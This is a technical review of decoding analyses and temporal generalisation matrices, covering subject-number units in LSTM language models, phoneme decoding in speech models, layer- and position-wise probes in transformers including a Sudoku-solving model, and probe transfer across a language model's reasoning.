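In the matrix for these sentences, decoding was already worse at steps 0 and 1, before the attractor appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues infer that part of the problem is a poor representation of the subject from the start. Errors in the labels could also produce this pattern. If someone had marked the wrong noun as the subject, the network and the decoder would both seem wrong even if both had identified the real subject.

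After the attractor, at steps 4 and 5, the scores fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues say that the network's states then "contain no information anymore" about number, but if so, the decoders should have scored about 50%. A decoder that is reliably wrong about a two-way choice is still using information, because reversing its answers would make it reliably right. King and colleagues interpret below-chance scores in their MEG data this way. In Giulianelli and colleagues' sentences, the attractor always has the opposite number to the subject, so a decoder that gives the subject's number 30% of the time gives the attractor's number the other 70%.

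The test sets were small, so it matters how far below chance the scores were. In Giulianelli and colleagues' earlier experiment with similar sentences, each set had about 50 to 100 sentences. A decoder that guessed on 50 sentences would score between about 36% and 64% in 95% of cases, so a score of 45% could easily be due to guessing.

How the researchers chose the sentences also makes low scores likely. They trained the decoders on sentences regardless of whether the network chose the right verb, but tested them on sentences selected because it chose the wrong one. If a decoder uses the same information as the network does to choose the verb, it should often be wrong in these sentences. King and Dehaene recommend looking for this kind of match between a decoder's errors and a person's, so the low scores are evidence that the decoders found something relevant.

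A test set with only mismatched nouns makes the scores harder to interpret. Let s be the subject's number and n the second noun's, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Suppose that the activity along the decoder's direction is

αs + βn

plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The weights α and β show how strongly each noun's number is present. When the nouns differ, n equals −s, so the activity is (α − β)s and the decoder gives the subject's number with probability Φ(α − β). When they match, the probability is Φ(α + β).

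| What the activity contains | α | β | Accuracy, nouns differ | Accuracy, nouns match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's number only | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Neither number | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both numbers, equally strong | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Second noun's number only | 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Subject's number in a reversed pattern | −1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

When the two nouns differ in number, a score at chance could mean that neither number is present or that both are present and cancel out. A score of 0.16 could mean that the second noun's number has replaced the subject's or that the subject's pattern has changed sign. Researchers can distinguish these cases by also testing sentences whose nouns match in number.

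### Two units that keep the subject's number

Lakretz and colleagues built their sentences from templates, which let them vary the two nouns independently. Their main method was ablation, which means disabling part of a network and measuring what it can no longer do. They set one unit's activity to zero, ran the agreement task, and repeated this for each of the 1,300 units.

Two units, both in the second layer, had far larger effects than the rest. Removing unit 776 reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 reduced it only when the subject was singular. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

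| Start of sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys" | 100 | – | – |
| "The boys near the cars" | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| "The boys near the car" | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "The boys near Pat" | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| "The boy near the car" | 99.2 | – | – |
| "The boy near the cars" | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |

Setting a unit to zero can disrupt a network in ways unrelated to the information the unit carries. Such general damage wouldn't explain these results, because zeroing each unit affected only one grammatical number and didn't affect the easiest sentences.

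The gates show how the two units keep the number. An LSTM updates a memory cell with the rule

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜc̃ₜ,

where fₜ is the forget gate, iₜ is the input gate, and c̃ₜ is the new content on offer. When the network reads a plural subject, unit 776 opens its input gate and almost closes its forget gate, so "plural" replaces the old content. From then until the verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the attractor barely affects the cell. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the stored number can influence the prediction. Unit 988 does the same for singular subjects.

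The forget gate has to stay very close to 1 for this to work. If nothing new entered the cell, a gate value of 0.98 at each of five words would leave 90% of the original value, while 0.5 would leave only 3%.

Another unit seems to control these gates. The activity of unit 1150 rises between the subject and its verb and drops abruptly afterwards, even when another verb comes in between. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. This suggests that the network uses the structure of the sentence to determine how long to keep the number. Removing unit 1150 alone had no effect comparable to removing either number unit. But in most tests with a second noun before the verb, Lakretz and colleagues found that removing it together with the other units that best reflected sentence structure reduced accuracy more than removing the same number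 of random units.

Chien, Zhang and Honey studied the same network in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020), using a method that needs no labels. They gave the network the same passage after different beginnings and measured how many words it took for the difference in each unit's activity to fall by about half. It took about three words for units 776 and 988, about seven for unit 1150, and less than three for roughly 70% of units.

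Three words is shorter than many of the gaps the number units have to bridge, but it isn't the limit of their memory. The shared passage began after ", and", where a new clause often starts, so a new subject would probably have replaced the stored number within a few words.

Units with the same kind of gate activity appear in other networks. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* reports them in 19 of 20 LSTMs trained on Italian text. In seven of those 19, the most important unit encoded both singular and plural, with opposite signs. When the subject was plural and the attractor singular, removing the two most important units reduced average accuracy to chance. Removing more reduced it below chance, because the networks then usually chose the singular verb.

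### The rest of the network follows the latest noun

Removing unit 776 or unit 988 had little effect when the subject and verb were close together, so other units must also carry grammatical number. To find out how, Lakretz and colleagues trained a decoder on the memory cells of all units except these two, using their values at the subject. They tested it at every word of sentences whose two nouns differed in number, which gives one row of a temporal generalisation matrix.

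The AUC was high at the subject, then dropped almost to zero at the second noun. At that point, the decoder ranked nearly every singular subject as more plural than nearly every plural one. Hupkes writes that the decoder "consistently predicts the opposite number", which is the number of the attractor. By contrast, decoders trained at the subject on either of the two special units alone stayed accurate throughout.

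An AUC near zero shows that the information has not disappeared. But because the two nouns always differed in number, the decoding results can't show whether the attractor's number had replaced the subject's or the subject's pattern had reversed. The ablation results support replacement. If the second noun always reversed the pattern, the remaining units would favour the wrong verb whether or not the nouns matched in number. But without unit 776, the network chose the correct plural verb 78.3% of the time after "The boys near the cars" and 48.0% of the time after "The boys near the car". Changing only the second noun therefore changed accuracy by 30 percentage points, compared with seven in the intact network.

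This reversal differs from one in which a lasting brain response changes sign. At the attractor, the same pattern still represents the same grammatical number, but that number now belongs to a different noun. The two kinds of reversal look the same in a matrix unless the data include sentences in which both nouns have the same number.

The latest noun does not fully determine the network's choice of verb, though. Without unit 776, the network was still right nearly half the time after phrases like "The boys near the car", where following the latest noun alone would have made it wrong almost every time. Some information about the subject may remain elsewhere in the network. The network may also be biased towards plural verb forms, which are more common in English because they look the same as the infinitive.

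Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of the short-range units, whose activity switches when a new noun appears. Removing all ten reduced accuracy in the easier sentences more than removing ten random units did. These units therefore affect the network's choice of verb, as well as being easy to decode.

The two groups of units could explain the shape of the 2018 matrix, since units 776 and 988 were among the memory cells that Giulianelli and colleagues decoded. Many units carry the subject's number when the model reads the subject, so a decoder trained at that step can give most of its weight to units that are about to switch. After the attractor, those units carry the wrong number, so a decoder trained then has to rely on units that have kept the right one. Those units already carried the subject's number at steps 1 and 2, so a decoder trained at step 4 should work there too. If this explanation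 is right, most of the stable period should disappear when the matrix is recomputed without units 776 and 988.

The same split suggests why the network makes mistakes. Lakretz and colleagues found that the two long-range units were almost always right, even when the network chose the wrong verb. Hupkes later compared their activity in correct and incorrect template sentences and found virtually no difference, so the short-range units may have outweighed them in the incorrect ones. In Wikipedia sentences, however, the long-range units' outputs just before the verb differed between correct and incorrect cases, mainly because of their forget and output gates. Mistakes there could also come from the long-range units failing to store or release the subject's number properly.

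### Changing the number at the subject

Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether the network uses the information their decoders had found. This was a more direct test than decoding, which shows what information is present, or ablation, which shows what happens when a unit stops working. They let the network read as far as the subject, changed its activity so that the decoders gave a better answer, and then let it read the rest of the sentence as usual.

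They used four decoders, one each for the outputs and memory cells of the two layers. At the subject, they compared each decoder's prediction with the correct number and moved the activity a small distance in the direction that reduced the error. For a logistic regression trained in the usual way, this gives

new activity = old activity + η(y − p)w,

where w is the vector of decoder weights, p is the predicted probability that the subject is plural, and y is 1 if it really is plural and 0 if not. Giulianelli and colleagues set the step size η to 0.5. If the subject is plural and the decoder gives a probability of 0.9, the activity moves by only 0.05w. If the decoder gives 0.2, it moves by 0.4w. The largest changes therefore go to sentences where the number seems to be badly represented.

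Accuracy on the agreement task rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for real sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense ones. In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than the correct "suggests". After the change, it gave "suggests" about twice the probability of "suggest".

The change also improved decoding at words after the subject, including decoding from the gates, which the researchers had not changed directly. The network's predictions for other words stayed much the same, so the change did not seem to disrupt the network in general.

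The gains are less impressive as counts: three more correct answers on the 41 real sentences and 18 more on the 369 nonsense sentences. The nonsense sentences are also not fully independent, because each group of nine shares the structure of one original.

The procedure provides evidence about cause and effect. If the decoders had relied on an accidental pattern that the network ignores, moving the activity along their weights should not have made the correct verb more likely. The procedure can't improve a language model in ordinary use because it requires knowing the correct number of the subject, and anyone who knew that could choose the right verb without the network.

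Giulianelli and colleagues do not report two comparisons that would have strengthened their case. Moving the activity by the same distance in random directions would show how much the choice of direction matters, and moving it towards the wrong grammatical number should reduce accuracy. Random changes would be unlikely to favour the correct verb consistently, but the gains are so small that the comparison would still be useful.

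Hupkes argues that an intervention like this shows whether the network uses what a decoder finds, which control labels leave open. Doing well on control labels shows that a decoder could have learned the real labels without finding anything the network uses, but not that it did.

Philosophers have used similar experiments to ask when a network represents something rather than merely containing information about it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes Harding's proposal that a system represents something only if it uses the information in its task and its activity can misrepresent the facts. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that interventions can provide evidence for both conditions. If removing information makes performance worse, the network was using it, and if correcting the information makes performance better, the network had represented it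 wrongly.

By this standard, the change at the subject is evidence of misrepresentation, because moving the activity towards the right number fixed some of the network's mistakes. *Representation in large language models* disputes that misrepresentation should be a requirement. Either way, both the intervention and the ablations are evidence that the network uses the number.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) found that changing a linear code for the subject's number altered the verbs predicted by BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. It cautions that when such a change has no effect, the model may still use a linear code that the method failed to find. The layout of the LSTM's units suggests another reason an intervention might have no effect. If a researcher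 changed only the short-range units at the subject, the attractor would overwrite the change before the verb. The subject's number could then seem to have no influence, even though units 776 and 988 were still carrying it.

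## Neural networks trained on speech

Knowledge of words and grammar might produce the narrow diagonal band in brain recordings of people listening to stories, or the band might appear in any system that has to keep track of fast, continuous sound. *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by repeating Gwilliams and colleagues' analysis on a network that had learned only from audio.

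In this recurrent network, five layers of filters turn the sound wave into one vector for every 10-millisecond frame, and three LSTM layers then combine each frame with earlier ones. The network learned from 6,000 hours of audiobooks, without transcripts or labels for sounds or words, by predicting its own vectors for the next 12 frames (120 milliseconds of speech).

### A decoder every 10 milliseconds

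Liu and colleagues played the network recordings of 40 speakers it had not been trained on, and took the 512 values in its second LSTM layer at each frame. They then trained linear decoders to identify the 39 speech sounds in the recordings, with a separate decoder for each of the 160 frames from 800 milliseconds before a sound's onset to 800 milliseconds after. The decoder for 70 milliseconds before onset, for example, predicted which sound would begin 70 milliseconds later. They trained the decoders on five utterances from each speaker and tested them on five others.

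They then did the same with log-mel features, which stood in for the raw input. These features are 40 numbers per frame that describe the audio's energy in different frequency bands.

| | Decodable from | Decodable for |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 180 ms before onset | 540 ms |
| Acoustic features | 110 ms before onset | 230 ms |

The average sound lasted 84 milliseconds, so even the acoustic features gave a window nearly three times that long. One reason is coarticulation, in which speakers start shaping the mouth for the next sound before they finish the current one, so each sound affects its neighbours. Sounds also vary in length, and the software that marked their onsets makes some errors. None of these factors requires memory, but they don't explain why the network's window is 310 milliseconds longer than the acoustic one.

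Liu and colleagues attribute the network's earlier start to prediction, which the network was trained to do. However, the objection about predictable sequences applies even more strongly here than to the acoustic features, because the current sound is much easier to identify from the network's vectors.

### The shape of the matrix

The full matrix takes far more computation, so Liu and colleagues used only four speakers and 32 minutes of speech. They made separate matrices for the first, second, third and fourth sounds of words, and drew contours around the cells where accuracy exceeded 0.2 or 0.4. Always guessing the most common sound would give an accuracy of 0.11.

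At the 0.4 contour threshold, a sound was decodable for more than 200 milliseconds on average, but no single pattern lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. The network therefore produced an elongated diagonal like the one in the brain recordings, without being taught any words or grammar.

First sounds also stayed decodable longer than second sounds, as they did in the brain, although the two groups had almost the same number of examples and average duration. Sounds later in a word were decodable further in advance. This fits the fact that sounds predict each other better within a word than across a word boundary.

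The matrices for the acoustic features had neither the elongated diagonal nor the longer window for first sounds. However, the acoustic decoders were much less accurate, which complicates the comparison because a contour's size depends on the height of the peak inside it. An invented matrix from Liu and colleagues' conference talk can show the problem. A decoder scores 90% at the time it was trained on, 80% one step away in either direction, and then 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. At a threshold of 40%, the decoder works for seven steps. If every score were half as far above 10%, the sequence would begin 50%, 45%, 35%, and the decoder would work for only three steps, although the code changes at the same rate. Drawing each contour at the same fraction of its own peak would make the comparison fairer.

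### What the raw input can rule out

A matrix computed from the raw input shows what the stimulus produces by itself. Coarticulation, errors in the marked onsets and correlations between neighbouring sounds affect both this matrix and the network's, because both are based on the same audio and onset markings. A shape that appears in both matrices therefore need not be due to the network, but one that appears only in the network's matrix must result from how the network transforms the input.

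Liu and colleagues go a step further and conclude that the network acquired the elongated diagonal during training. The acoustic comparison can't establish this, because a network with random weights also does something to its input. Consider a simple recurrent network that updates its state by the rule

hₜ = Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ,

where xₜ is the input and W and U are fixed tables of weights. An input x adds Ux to the state when it arrives, WUx one step later, and W²Ux the step after that. Suppose that W is a random rotation of 512 dimensions. The cosine between Ux and WUx then averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the network changes the code almost completely at every step. Its matrix would have a diagonal band even though it had learned nothing. An untrained LSTM would not behave exactly like this, but the example shows why researchers need to test one.

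Chrupała (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, compares trained and untrained networks for spoken language and calls it crucial to report results from randomly initialised models. Decoders can perform well above chance even on untrained models. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) reports that decoders distinguished "l" from "r" with 90–99% accuracy in trained speech models and 62–71% in untrained ones, where guessing would give about 50%.

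A pattern can be absent from the acoustic features but present in an untrained network. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, averaged the vectors of words of equal length at each point from start to end. In all ten trained models they examined, the average traced a rough circle, completing about one turn per word. The log-mel features showed no circle, and neither did an untrained version of Whisper, a speech-recognition model. But an untrained version of HuBERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden stretches of audio, showed a flatter circle. If the researchers had compared the trained models only with log-mel features, they would have attributed the circle entirely to training.

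They distinguished the trained HuBERT from the untrained one by examining individual words. They marked a word boundary wherever the path completed a turn, and measured accuracy with the F-score, which combines the share of marked boundaries that were real with the share of real boundaries that were marked. The trained model reached 66.0% and the untrained one 16.5%. The circle in the untrained model therefore appeared mostly in averages, not in individual words. Liu and colleagues scored their decoders on individual sounds, which avoids mistaking a pattern in averages for one in individual sounds, but they did not test an untrained copy of their network.

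Training probably shaped the diagonal, since it made the sounds much easier to decode, but it is still unknown how much of the band comes from the recurrent design. In a later talk, *Analyzing self-supervised speech representations*, Liu asks whether the same network would show the pattern if it learned from audio other than speech.

### Transfer between contexts

Gwilliams and colleagues found that their decoders partly transferred between word positions, and concluded that part of the code for a sound is the same in every position. Liu and colleagues argue that this doesn't follow. The same vowel usually sounds similar in different words, so a decoder could transfer between them even if the listener's brain had no context-independent code.

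To test this, the researchers decoded only vowels, which kept the mix of labels similar across contexts. They defined context by which of four positions the vowel held in a word and, separately, by the types of consonant on either side. They used six combinations of plosives such as "t", fricatives such as "s", and nasals such as "n". They trained decoders in each context and tested them in all the others.

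Decoders trained in one context transferred partly to others in the network and more weakly in the acoustic features. Decoders tended to transfer well between the same pairs of contexts in both, with a correlation of 0.97 across 12 pairs of positions and 0.60 across 30 pairs of consonant contexts. For example, in both the network and the acoustic features, decoders trained on vowels between two fricatives did relatively badly on vowels between a plosive and a nasal. This is probably because speakers start letting air through the nose before they reach the nasal, which changes the vowel.

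These correlations show that acoustic similarity affects transfer, but not that it explains all of the transfer. A correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. If three pairs scored 5, 10 and 15 points above baseline with acoustic features and 25, 30 and 35 points above it in the network, the correlation would be 1, even though every pair scored 20 points higher in the network. A code independent of context could produce those extra points. The lower correlation, 0.60, also allows for other influences, because acoustic transfer accounts for about a third of the variation between pairs (0.60² = 0.36).

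Liu and colleagues accept that learning may have added some context-independent coding, but they argue that partial transfer isn't enough to prove it. This also holds for the brain recordings, because Gwilliams and colleagues did not report how well acoustic features transferred between positions.

### Directions for the previous, current and next sound

A temporal generalisation matrix shows that the code for a sound changes, but not what determines the code at each moment. Work on three transformers (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM) suggests one answer. All three learned from unlabelled English speech by filling in hidden stretches of audio. They use the audio on both sides of a gap, so the vector at one moment can contain information about later sounds without the model having to predict them.

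Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, looked for a direction in these vectors for each phonetic feature. They defined it as a difference between two averages:

v = (average vector of sounds with the feature) − (average vector of sounds without it).

For voicing, v is the average for sounds such as "b" and "d" minus the average for sounds such as "p" and "t". In the earlier model, v would be twice the label's effect aₜ, so the two point in the same direction.

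If features correspond to directions, adding the difference between "d" and "t" to the vector for "p" should give something close to "b". Choi and colleagues counted such an analogy as successful if the result resembled real examples of "b" more than other sounds did, though less than one "b" resembles another. In the best layer of each model, 94% of analogies succeeded in HuBERT, 92% in WavLM and 61% in wav2vec 2.0, while none succeeded with log-mel features.

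A follow-up study from March 2026, which *Orthogonal Subspace Demo* illustrates interactively, extended the method to neighbouring sounds. The researchers took a single frame from the middle of each sound and grouped these frames by the features of a neighbour instead of the sound itself. The direction for the voicing of the previous sound, for instance, is

v₋₁ = (average frame when the previous sound is voiced) − (average frame when it is unvoiced).

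They used the same method to calculate v₀ for the current sound and v₊₁ for the next one, and also applied it to the sounds two back and two ahead.

In the last layer of WavLM, directions for different positions were nearly at right angles. Within one position, the cosines were strongly negative for phonetic opposites such as high and low vowels, and positive for related features such as nasality and voicing. This pattern was the same at every position, although the directions themselves differed. In every layer of all three models, the average absolute cosine was larger within a position than between positions.

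Two random directions in a space with a thousand dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so a low cosine is not remarkable in itself. The important finding is that voicing has such different directions for the previous sound and the current one. Correlations between neighbouring sounds can't easily explain this, because they would usually make the measured directions more alike. If the true directions are at right angles and equally strong, and the voicing of neighbouring sounds has a correlation of ρ, then each average includes some of the neighbour's effect. The measured cosine is then 2ρ/(1 + ρ²), which is 0.55 when ρ = 0.3.

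The models differed in how far a sound's features spread into its neighbours. In WavLM, analogies for a sound worked well on frames from that sound, less well on frames from adjacent sounds, and almost never on frames two sounds away. HuBERT behaved similarly in English, but the pattern was weaker in recordings of 95 other languages. Wav2vec 2.0 did poorly on both the English and the multilingual recordings. The feature directions also became shorter with distance from the sound, so a neighbour's features affected a frame less than the current sound's features did.

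### How such directions would produce a diagonal

The words "best" and "bent" differ in whether the third sound is nasal. During the vowel, that sound is the next one, so its nasality affects the activity along v₊₁. During the "s" or "n", the effect is along v₀, and during the "t" it is along v₋₁. The network can therefore treat each position relative to the current sound in a fixed way, while the code for any particular sound keeps changing.

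To put numbers on this, suppose that every pair of these directions has a cosine of 0.1. Let the effect be 1.5 times the noise for the current sound and equal to the noise for its neighbours. The accuracy formula from the earlier model then gives:

| Decoder trained during | Tested during the vowel | Tested during "s" or "n" | Tested during "t" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vowel | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
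| "s" or "n" | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| "t" | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The resulting matrix is diagonal. As in the "pest" and "pets" example, the decoder trained during the "t" always reads the previous sound, so during the "n" it responds to the vowel and its accuracy is near chance.

The same activity would produce a square instead of a diagonal if the label at each moment were the nasality of the preceding sound. The label's effect would then always lie along v₋₁, so a decoder trained at any moment would score 0.84 at every other moment. A diagonal can therefore appear even when part of the network's code is stable, because the researcher's label follows one particular sound while the network's directions follow positions relative to the present.

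This link is an inference, since the follow-up study did not compute a temporal generalisation matrix. The study also examined transformers, whereas Liu and colleagues examined a recurrent network that can't use later audio. However, the timing is consistent with the link. If the code changes when a new sound begins, each pattern should last about as long as one sound, and the 84-millisecond average is close to the 100-millisecond limit in Liu and colleagues' matrices.

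The follow-up study also found that WavLM's directions change at the boundaries between sounds. When a voiced sound followed an unvoiced one, the frames stopped matching "the next sound is voiced" and began matching "the current sound is voiced" at about the point where human annotators had placed the boundary. If the code changed at a fixed pace, the changes would not consistently line up with these boundaries. Gwilliams and colleagues found that decoders generalised for longer during long sounds, which suggests that the brain's code also depends partly on the sounds.

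Researchers could test this explanation by stretching or compressing each sound to a standard length before computing the matrix. If the code changes at the boundaries, the smooth band should separate into blocks, one for each position. If the code changes at a fixed pace, differences in timing should blur the band.

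## Transformers: testing decoders across layers and token positions

A recurrent network has one state at each step, so a training time and a test time are enough to identify a cell in its matrix. A transformer has a separate vector for every layer at every token position. Each decoder therefore comes from one layer ℓ and one position p, and researchers can test it at any layer m and position q. The full set of scores has four indices:

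S(ℓ, p; m, q).

For a model with 32 layers and a text of 100 tokens, that means 3,200 decoders and about 10 million scores. Studies report slices of this object instead:

| Slice | Held fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer | Token position | Training layer and test layer |
| Position by position | Layer | Training position and test position |
| One decoder along the text | Layer and training position | Test position |
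| Two moments | Layer | Test position, with only two values |

Good decoder transfer is less informative between layers than between positions. Each layer adds its output to the vector already there, so if a label's effect on the vector is a, the next layer turns it into a + b. Even if b is as long as a and at right angles to it, the cosine between the old effect and the new one is 0.71. Neighbouring layers therefore tend to share a code unless a layer makes a large change. Positions have no similar link, because the vector at "near" starts from the word "near", not from the vector at "boys".

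### Fetching information instead of carrying it

Positions exchange information through attention. At position q, each attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) adds

Σ α_qp W x_p

to the vector, where x_p is the vector at position p, W is a fixed table of weights, and the α_qp are shares of attention that add up to 1. In a model that reads from left to right, p can be q itself or any earlier position. Information can therefore move only to later positions and higher layers.

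Suppose that the subject's grammatical number has the effect a on the vector at "boys", at 1.5 times the noise. No head at "near" or "the" attends to "boys", but a head at "car" gives it all its attention, which adds Wa there. If W keeps the length of a, the accuracy formula from the earlier model gives:

| Decoder | "boys" | "near" | "the" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New decoder at each word | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
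| Decoder from "boys", W keeps the direction | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Decoder from "boys", W turns it by 90 degrees | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A recurrent network whose whole state is readable can't show the gap in the first row unless it has permanently lost the number. This is why the LSTM needed units that held the number at every word.

The other two rows show that whether fetched information arrives in its original code depends on W. When it does, the generalisation matrix looks like King and Dehaene's reactivated shape.

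*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) looks for reinstated temporal context in single attention heads. For each head, it fits a direction that ranks items by time, and requires the same direction to work both on what the head stored when the model read the text and on the head's activity at retrieval. If the order reverses between the two, that counts against the head.

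Some transfer of this kind follows from the design of attention. Before the output projection, a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so a linear decoder's score for the output is the same weighted average of its scores for those vectors. If the decoder fails on the output, the head may have attended to the wrong token positions.

### A transformer that solves Sudoku

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, tested the same kind of decoder along both axes. They used Sudoku, in which the player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears exactly once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. They call these 27 rows, columns and boxes "substructures".

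A transformer with eight layers and 576-dimensional vectors was trained on 2.7 million puzzles written out as sequences. Each token gives a cell and its digit. The clues come first, followed by an end marker and then the moves of a solving program, including its guesses and backtracking. On 150,000 new puzzles, the model filled 98.4% of cells correctly and solved 97.5% of grids.

Each decoder answered one yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a 3 in the top row. There was one decoder for each combination of nine digits and 27 substructures, or 243 in total. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained them at the marker on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on another 1,280. The marker is the same token in every puzzle, so the details of the board must have reached it from the clues through attention.

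The main score was exact match, which counts a digit as correct only if the decoders are right about it in all 27 substructures. This is strict, because if 27 independent answers were each right 90% of the time, all 27 would be right only 6% of the time. Exact match was still perfect in the middle layers, whereas decoders that predicted the digit in each cell reached only about 80%.

The best-performing labels match the rules of the puzzle, since a digit can go in a cell only if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. Kniazev and Fijalkow also found attention heads that concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes. When they replaced one such head's output with its average, illegal moves became more likely in that head's region and slightly less likely in a comparison region. They found the same for two other heads. This supports the view that these heads retrieve the information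 the decoders find.

### The Sudoku code across layers

To build the layer-by-layer matrix, Kniazev and Fijalkow trained decoders at each layer and tested them at all the others, always at the marker. Decoders from layers 1–3 did not transfer to any later layer. Those from layers 4–7 transferred almost perfectly to one another's layers, which produced a square in the matrix.

Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the representation is absent in the early layers, appears at layer 4 and remains stable through layer 7. The square is strong evidence for a lasting code, because exact match requires the threshold to fit as well as the direction. This requirement also makes the failures in the early layers harder to interpret, since a shift in average activity would lower exact match even if the label's direction had not changed. New decoders at layers 1–3 also did worse than those at layer 4, so the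 information was less readable there. A matrix of AUC scores would show whether the early layers already contained part of the later code.

### The Sudoku code across solving steps

Kniazev and Fijalkow then froze the decoders from the marker and tested them after each later move, using the board at that point as the label. Exact match fell steadily towards zero as the grid filled up. The same decoders' AUC stayed at about 1.0 for layers 4–7 and dipped to about 0.98 for layer 8. The decoders still ranked nearly every case correctly, but their thresholds were in the wrong place.

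Their explanation is that almost every digit is present in almost every substructure by the end, so a threshold learned on a sparse board no longer fits. The change in proportions can't be the whole explanation, because if the scores for "present" and "absent" had stayed the same, the old threshold would still have separated them. The scores must also have moved, as they do in the earlier model when the average activity shifts by δ.

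Layer 8 shows signs of such a shift. Its mean squared error approached 1 near the end of the puzzle, which means that the decoders' predictions were confident and almost all wrong. Since nearly every digit was present by then, the decoders must have been predicting "absent".

An AUC of 1.0 also makes new decoders at the later steps unnecessary, because they could not do better. But the direction could still have changed. If the label's effect is six times the noise, rotating the direction by 60 degrees still leaves an AUC above 0.9999. The cosines between decoders trained at different steps would be a more sensitive test.

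A lasting code is also more likely here than in the speech studies, because the Sudoku labels always describe the current board, whereas the speech labels followed one particular sound as it moved into the past. A network that updates its representation of the board in a fixed format will produce a square even though the contents keep changing.

### Does the Sudoku model use the code?

To test whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed the activity at the marker to look as if the model had already made its next move. They took the vector from one step later, when the digit was in place, and copied its components along the three directions for the digit's row, column and box into the marker's activity.

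The effect was largest at layer 4, where the move's average raw score fell from 16.8 to −7.9 and the model's first choice changed in more than 99% of cases. At layers 3 and 4, the new first choice was a valid move on the original board in 73–76% of cases, so the intervention did not simply ruin the model's processing.

This is good evidence that the directions matter, but the size of the effect is less certain. The two vectors came from different tokens, the marker and a move, so patching may also have copied differences unrelated to the digit. Kniazev and Fijalkow note that they used only one patching procedure. Making changes of the same size in random directions would show how much of the drop is specific to these three directions.

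These results come from a small model trained on a single kind of puzzle with exact rules. Large language models have to represent properties that are much less clearly defined, and their decoders rarely score so close to perfect.

### Word order in the layers of a Greek language model

In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) used King and Dehaene's method to compute a full layer-by-layer matrix for a language model with eight billion parameters. The decoders had to distinguish the usual word order from verb-first order inside a relative clause, in 128 Greek sentences built from templates. Greek allows the verb to come before or after the subject without changing the meaning, because case endings mark the subject and object.

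Decoders from about layers 5 to 19 worked across much of that range, but scores fell towards chance in the final layers. A single decoder trained on layers 20–31 together had a below-chance AUC on the earlier layers, and the weights changed sign around layer 22. The researchers conclude that the late layers recode word order towards the usual form.

In the early layers where transfer was significantly below chance, the late decoder labelled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as having the usual order. This is weaker evidence of a reversal than it seems, because the decoder also gave that label to 98.0% of the sentences that did have the usual order, so its accuracy was 49.3%. Labels that hardly depend on the sentence point to a shifted threshold, as in the Sudoku model. Only the below-chance AUC suggests a reversal, because a uniform shift in the scores can't change their order.

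The reversal may also not involve a direction in the residual stream, because the decoders used four summary statistics of the activity after the clause begins (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis) rather than the vectors themselves. Any of these statistics could change its relation to word order while individual directions kept theirs. The pattern recurred in two related models and with 1,024 sentences, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the first test set. A matrix computed from the full vectors would show whether the code itself reverses.

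### Before and after a chain of reasoning

A drop between two positions is even harder to interpret when the study reports only one or two cells. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) studied how language models weigh conflicting sources. The models read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source described either a suitable method or one made of technical jargon that did not fit the problem.

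The researchers trained decoders to distinguish the two kinds of method from the vector at the last token of the prompt, in layer 8. They trained on one subject area, such as marketing, and tested on another, such as public health. They then applied the decoder at the token just after the model's written reasoning:

| Model | AUC before reasoning | AUC after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 0.83 | 0.64 |
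| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the signal degrades during reasoning. They describe using the same decoder at both positions, which suggests that its weights did not change. If so, the lower scores are off-diagonal cells, and a change in how the information is encoded could explain them just as well as a loss of information.

The most important missing cell is for a decoder trained and tested after the reasoning. If it also scored about 0.64 in Qwen, the information would be less readable at that position. If it scored about 0.83, the information would still be there in a different code. It would also help to test this decoder before the reasoning. A high score there, despite a low score after the reasoning, would suggest that the signal had weakened but the code had stayed the same.

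Pradhan and Goley chose layer 8 because transfer between subject areas was best there before the reasoning, but a different layer could be best afterwards. Every test also crossed subject areas, so the scores measure only the part of the code that the areas share, and each area could still have a strong signal of its own.

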